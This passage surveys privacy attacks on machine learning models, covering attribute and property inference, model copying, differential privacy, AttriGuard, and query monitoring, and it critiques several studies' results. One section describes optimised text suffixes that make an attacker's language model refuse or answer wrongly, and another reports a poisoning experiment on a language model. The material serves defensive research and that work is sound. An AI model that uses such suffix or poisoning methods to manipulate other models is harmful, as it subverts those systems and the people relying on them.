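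This may explain why Struppek and colleagues' results differ from those of Waheed and colleagues. Gender helps a face recognition model distinguish people, so a model that relies on robust features is likely to represent it. Race and sex were less useful to the models that Waheed and colleagues tested. The attacks also differed. Struppek and colleagues inferred an attribute of everyone in a class and could average over many photographs, whereas Waheed and colleagues inferred it from the output for one record.

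*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports that recent defences against model inversion work by making the model rely on non-robust features, which also makes it more vulnerable to adversarial examples. It also introduces a training method that lets the developer trade privacy against robustness.

### Defending against both attacks at once

Zhang, Noorbakhsh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust and Privacy-Preserving Representations via Information Theory*, consider an attacker who attempts both evasion and attribute inference using embeddings that a developer has shared. They train the network to produce embeddings that reveal little about the sensitive attribute, retain other information about the input, and change little under the worst perturbation that PGD finds. Two weights set the importance of privacy and robustness. On CelebA, where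 the task was to detect grey hair and the sensitive attribute was gender, the results were:

| Privacy weight | Robustness weight | Task accuracy, unaltered photographs | Task accuracy, under attack | Accuracy of attribute inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

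Robustness alone didn't keep gender private. The results include no model trained without either defence, though, so they don't show that robustness made the leak worse. Zhang and colleagues take the falling accuracy under attack as evidence that protecting privacy reduces robustness. But they lowered the robustness weight each time they raised the privacy weight, which would reduce robustness on its own.

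They support the trade-off with a theorem:

error rate under attack ≥ Δ − 2 · R · C · A

Here A is the attribute inference attacker's advantage, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect inference. R limits the length of the embeddings, C limits how sharply the classifier can respond to them, and Δ is the difference in how common the predicted class is between the groups. Suppose 40 percent of men and 10 percent of women have grey hair, so Δ is 0.3. If the embeddings contain no information about gender, the classifier must predict grey hair equally often for men and women, so it must make mistakes.

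The bound can't hold for the overall error rate, although Zhang and colleagues state it that way. With equal numbers of men and women, a classifier that never predicts grey hair is wrong for 40 percent of one group and 10 percent of the other. That is 25 percent overall, which is below the bound of 30 percent. The bound does hold for the sum of the two groups' error rates, which is 50 percent here. Zhang and colleagues prove the same bound for unaltered inputs, so the theorem shows that protecting privacy can reduce accuracy, but not that it causes any additional loss of robustness.

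The joint method still reduced attribute inference more than a combination of two existing defences did, to 0.62 rather than 0.65, at the same accuracy under attack (0.79). Randomized smoothing, which Jin and colleagues used to limit the age search, also addresses both attacks with one mechanism.

### Does a robust model become easier to copy?

A copied model can help an attacker prepare both attacks, so a defence that makes copying easier could help the attacker with both. Waheed and colleagues found that the copy's fidelity to the target often rose with the strength of the target's adversarial training. They suggest that robust models may have more predictable decision boundaries, but say this needs further study.

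The paper's table for this experiment doesn't include fidelity for copies of undefended models, so the next table adds those figures from a separate experiment in the same paper for comparison. FMNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | No defence, from the other experiment | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CENSUS | 99.12 | 95.30 | 96.44 | 96.95 | 98.34 |
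| FMNIST | 92.89 | 92.42 | 94.76 | 95.78 | 96.16 |
| LFW | 94.55 | 87.91 | 89.11 | 90.73 | 99.74 |
| CIFAR10 | 86.52 | 83.94 | 79.17 | 78.94 | 86.77 |

In 11 of the 16 settings, a copy of the defended model agreed with it less often than a copy of an undefended model agreed with its original. This comparison is rough because the undefended models may have been trained somewhat differently, but it doesn't support the idea that adversarial training generally makes copying easier.

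The most striking figure, 99.74 percent on LFW, may have arisen because the target gave almost every photograph the same label, which would make it easy to copy. The target's accuracy in that setting had fallen to 66 percent, and the copy's accuracy was the same, which is consistent with this explanation.

### What differential privacy limits

Differential privacy limits how much one training record can affect the trained model. Let D and D′ be training sets that differ in one record, and let O be any set of possible trained models. Training is differentially private if

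Pr[ training on D gives a model in O ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ training on D′ gives a model in O ] + δ

This ε is the privacy budget, not the limit on a perturbation. A smaller budget gives stronger protection, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. The developer achieves this protection by limiting the size of each record's gradient during training and adding random noise.

The definition directly limits membership inference. If half the tested records are members and δ is negligible, no attack can have an accuracy above

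e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

The limit is 73 percent with a budget of 1 and 99.995 percent with a budget of 10.

Differential privacy guarantees little protection against property inference, because a property such as the share of women in a dataset depends on many records. When two datasets differ in k records, the factor that bounds how much output probabilities can change grows from e^ε to e^(kε). Reducing the share of women in 10,000 records from 50 to 20 percent means replacing 3,000 records. Even with a privacy budget of ε = 1, the factor is then e^3000, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

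In a poisoning experiment on a language model with three billion parameters, Waheed and colleagues found that this protection weakened when the attacker tampered with more training records. Differential privacy with a privacy budget of 1 cut the attack's success rate from 99 to 2 percent when 67 records were tampered with. With 3,367 tampered records, the attack still succeeded 99 percent of the time.

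Differential privacy's guarantee also doesn't fully cover attribute inference. It limits what the model reveals as a result of a particular person's record being in the training data. It doesn't hide general relations, such as the one between genes and warfarin dose, or protect a new photograph that someone submits to the model. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan note that researchers have defined attribute privacy and distribution privacy for database queries, but that adapting these definitions to machine learning remains an open problem.

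Evidence is mixed on how differentially private training affects evasion. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* cites work from 2021 in which parts of this training made models easier to fool, and a 2023 analysis showing that models trained this way can also be robust.

### The attack chain under differential privacy

Liu and colleagues tested their combinations on ResNet18 networks trained with privacy budgets of 10, 20 and 50. These budgets are large, but the noise still badly damaged two of the three models. The table shows the target's test accuracy with a 5:5 split, the accuracy of attribute inference after resampling guided by property inference, and the accuracy of property inference without and with perturbation sizes.

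| Dataset | Budget | Target model | Attribute inference, assisted | Property inference alone | With perturbation sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 10 | 0.762 | 0.769 | 0.740 | 0.790 |
| CelebA | 20 | 0.767 | 0.772 | 0.730 | 0.770 |
| CelebA | 50 | 0.740 | 0.778 | 0.710 | 0.740 |
| CIFAR10 | 10 | 0.327 | 0.743 | 0.890 | 0.610 |
| CIFAR10 | 20 | 0.402 | 0.786 | 0.790 | 0.540 |
| CIFAR10 | 50 | 0.456 | 0.785 | 0.790 | 0.670 |
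| Places | 10 | 0.233 | 0.829 | 0.830 | 0.670 |
| Places | 20 | 0.249 | 0.880 | 0.830 | 0.790 |
| Places | 50 | 0.295 | 0.825 | 0.890 | 0.780 |

Assisted attribute inference remained well above chance in every case. On CIFAR10, differential privacy with a privacy budget of 10 cut the target model's accuracy from 67.7 to 32.7 percent, but the attack still distinguished animals from vehicles 74 percent of the time. The same pattern held for the badly trained BERT copies.

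Liu and colleagues conclude that differential privacy is even less effective against the combination than against single attacks. Their results can't show this for attribute inference, because on its own the attack gave every image the same label in all nine settings. The comparison is again with an attack that had failed completely.

Using perturbation sizes improved property inference on CelebA by 3 to 5 points, but each gain was less than one standard error. It made inference worse in all six settings on the other datasets. The largest drop, from 0.890 to 0.610 on CIFAR10, is nearly five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. An attacker would do better without the adversarial examples.

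It is odd that extra information hurt so much, because a good classifier should learn to ignore useless inputs. Liu and colleagues blame noise in the models' outputs. The attack's classifier receives one distance for every query image but learns from a limited number of shadow models, so it probably fitted patterns in the shadow models' distances that didn't hold for the target models.

On CelebA, differential privacy made property inference easier. With it, the attack identified the training proportions 71 to 74 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for ResNet18 without it. With a privacy budget of 10, the target's test accuracy was 0.730 after training on a 2:8 split and 0.762 after training on a 5:5 split, a difference of 3.2 points. Without differential privacy, the difference was at most 1.2 points for the other two networks. The noise seems to have made the models more sensitive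 to the training proportions, which would give the attacker more to detect.

Liu and colleagues also report that adversarial examples partly bypass the protection against membership inference. In one CIFAR10 experiment, using perturbation sizes raised the attack's accuracy from 0.529 to 0.659. The guarantee allows almost perfect membership inference at these budgets, so this result doesn't violate it. But the CIFAR10 models were slightly less accurate on their training images than on test images, so they showed no sign of the overfitting that perturbation sizes normally detect, and it is unclear what the attack was measuring.

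### Using adversarial examples to protect people

Adversarial examples can fool a classifier that an attacker uses to infer attributes. *AttriGuard* (Jia and Gong, 2018) uses this to protect people's public data. The attacker in that paper trains a classifier to guess which of 25 cities someone has lived in from the apps they have rated. This classifier is the attacker's own tool, not a target model they are trying to learn from.

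AttriGuard works in two phases. The defender doesn't know the attacker's classifier, so they train their own and rely on changes that fool it transferring to the attacker's. In the first phase, the defender searches for the smallest change rᵢ that makes their classifier predict each city i. Size is measured by the number of ratings changed, and the user can choose whether the defender may edit existing ratings, add new ones or do both.

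In the second phase, the defender picks one of the 25 changes at random and applies it. Without a limit on the changes, the defender would choose each city with a target probability pᵢ, such as its share of the population. To keep the average number of changed ratings within a budget β, the defender instead uses the probability

qᵢ = pᵢ / ( μ · size(rᵢ) + λ )

where μ and λ are set so that the probabilities add up to 1 and the average number of changes equals β. Larger changes therefore become less likely. Suppose there are only two cities, each with a target probability of one half, and the classifier already predicts the first. If making it predict the second takes five changes and the budget is two, the defender can choose the second city 2/5 = 40 percent of the time.

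The random choice also means the defender doesn't have to know the user's real city. Jia and Gong (2019), in *Defending against Machine Learning based Inference Attacks via Adversarial Examples*, point out that a defender who stored everyone's private attributes would be a single point of failure.

The test used data from 16,238 users, who had rated 23 apps on average. Always guessing the most popular city was right 10 percent of the time, while the attackers' ordinary classifiers were right 39 to 44 percent. Changing an average of at most four ratings per user cut the accuracy of several attacks by 75 percent, to about 10 percent. When the attacker and defender trained on entirely different users, the attacker's accuracy stayed below 15 percent.

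Four attackers adapted to the defence. Three used classifiers designed to resist adversarial examples: one used adversarial training, one used defensive distillation, and one took a majority vote over 100 random points near the user's data. The fourth tried to remove the defence's changes by assuming that a few underlying tastes explain most people's ratings. Adversarial training made almost no difference to the attack, and distillation helped it slightly. Removing the changes made the attack more resistant to the defence, but its accuracy started at only 27 percent and also fell towards the baseline.

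Jia and Gong say that better methods of detecting the defence's changes may exist, and that more robust classifiers would force the defender to change more ratings. Progress in defending models against evasion could therefore help attackers who infer attributes. The tests cover only a single release of data, and an attacker who sees earlier versions may learn more.

Local differential privacy, in which users add noise to their own data before sharing it, needed much larger changes to the data than AttriGuard did for the same protection. It is designed to make any two people's records hard to distinguish, while AttriGuard has to hide only one attribute.

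### Recovering what a defence has hidden

Some face recognition systems transform face embeddings to hide attributes such as gender while still recognising the person. *An Attack on Facial Soft-biometric Privacy Enhancement* (Osorio-Roig, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2021) shows that an attacker can still recover these attributes, because similar faces tend to share them. The attacker compares a protected embedding with a small database of labelled faces that have gone through the same transformation, then takes the attribute from the closest matches. The system can't easily remove this similarity because it uses it to recognise people.

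*Reversing Deep Face Embeddings with Probable Privacy Protection* (2023) reconstructs faces from protected embeddings with an accuracy of up to about 98 percent, depending on the complexity of the protection. The results show the risk of testing a privacy defence only against attackers who don't account for it, as Song and Shmatikov also found when they undid the censoring of their embeddings. They don't show that AttriGuard fails, because the protection schemes tested don't use adversarial perturbations.

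### When a language model does the inference

An attacker can now ask a language model to guess someone's age, income or location from their posts. As with AttriGuard, the model is the attacker's tool, not the target. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that changes users' text before they publish it.

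One part of the defence rewrites the passages that reveal the most. The other adds a short suffix, found by repeated random changes, that makes the attacker's model likely to refuse the request. The search needs the model's token probabilities, so the researchers applied it only to open models.

On synthetic comments, the full defence cut Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 53.71 percent to between 0.19 and 1.52 percent, depending on which model did the rewriting. But an attacker can guess the attribute if the model refuses to answer, and under a stricter measure that allows for this, the attack still succeeded about 13 to 14 percent of the time. The suffix protects a text only while it remains attached.

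Against closed models, the users could rely only on rewriting. Rewriting by GPT-4o cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 68.38 to 23.81 percent and GPT-4o's own accuracy from 71.24 to 26.67 percent. An earlier rewriting method did slightly better against GPT-4o, cutting its accuracy to 25.71 percent. Current models are much more capable than these and may infer more from the rewritten text.

Qwen2.5 tended to answer even after starting to refuse, so Yan and colleagues instead used suffixes that steered it to a wrong answer. This cut its accuracy from 57.52 to 10.29 percent, or to 4.38 percent with rewriting. If an attribute has only two values, however, an attacker who knows about the defence can reverse a reliably wrong answer to get the right one. AttriGuard's random choice avoids this problem.

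### Perturbing an input can spoil its attribute

If a perturbation can protect someone from attribute inference, an attacker's own adversarial example might do the same by accident. Whether it does depends on its direction. In the earlier linear classifier with weights (3, 4) and a margin of 10, the shortest adversarial perturbation is (−1.2, −1.6). Suppose the attacker infers an attribute from a second score with weights v. The perturbation changes this score by

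v₁ · (−1.2) + v₂ · (−1.6)

With v = (4, −3), the score does not change and attribute inference works as before. With v = (3, 4), the score falls by 10, which is enough to flip any guess with a margin below 10. In CIFAR10, a perturbation that makes a network classify a cat as a dog may leave the animal attribute intact, but one that makes it classify the cat as a truck probably won't.

A single attacker who holds the original photograph can avoid the problem by inferring the attribute before altering the photograph. The problem is greater when two attackers cooperate and the second receives only the altered photographs. The problem also affects the conjecture that adversarial examples make good auxiliary data for attribute inference. An altered photograph keeps its correct attribute label, but its embedding may now resemble those of people with the other value, and a classifier trained on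 enough such pairs would learn the wrong relation between embeddings and the attribute. No known study has measured how much this matters.

### Restricting outputs and monitoring queries

An operator can also leave the model unchanged and limit what users see and send. No one seems to have measured how this affects attacks that combine evasion with attribute inference, but the requirements of each attack suggest which links between the two would weaken.

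| Link | Labels without scores | Low query limit | Detection of near-duplicate queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring perturbation sizes from scores | Stops working; a label-only search can replace it | Large effect | Large effect |
| Property inference from scores | Loses most of its detail | Small effect | Little effect |
| Inferring an attribute by trying its values | Label-only version still works | Small effect | Could reveal the attack |
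| Copying the model with ordinary inputs | Copy stays accurate but transfers less well | Limits the copy's quality | Little effect |
| Inferring an attribute from the target's embeddings | No effect if the attacker already has them | No effect if the attacker has the model | No effect if the attacker has the model |

Measuring perturbation sizes is the step most vulnerable to defences. If each search takes 100 queries, a limit of 1,000 queries a day means that measuring 1,000 images takes 100 days, whereas ordinary property inference would take one. The queries in each search are also slight variations on one image, which is the pattern near-duplicate detectors are designed to catch.

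Removing the scores would force the attacker to use a label-only search, which can take thousands of queries per record. It would also take away most of the information that property inference uses, leaving only the share of query images in each class.

These limits do less to stop attribute inference. The age search needs only labels and 15 queries, although a monitor might notice that the queries differ in a single field. Copying the model also works fairly well without scores, as the Yelp experiment by He and colleagues showed, although fewer of the copy's adversarial texts then transferred.

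None of this would stop the full chain as Liu and colleagues tested it. Their white-box attacker can run every step privately, so the operator has no queries to count or compare.

Monitoring also puts privacy at risk because the operator has to keep earlier queries, or fingerprints of them, to recognise near-duplicates. In a medical or face recognition service, that creates a new collection of patient records or photographs, often of people who never agreed to it, along with a record of who asked about them.

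An embedding can reveal race or gender to anyone who obtains it, so storing embeddings instead of photographs would give only limited protection. A fingerprint that detects near-duplicates must stay similar when the input changes slightly, and Osorio-Roig and colleagues used the same kind of similarity to recover hidden attributes. Deleting the stored data sooner reduces the harm from a breach but leaves the monitor with fewer earlier queries to compare.
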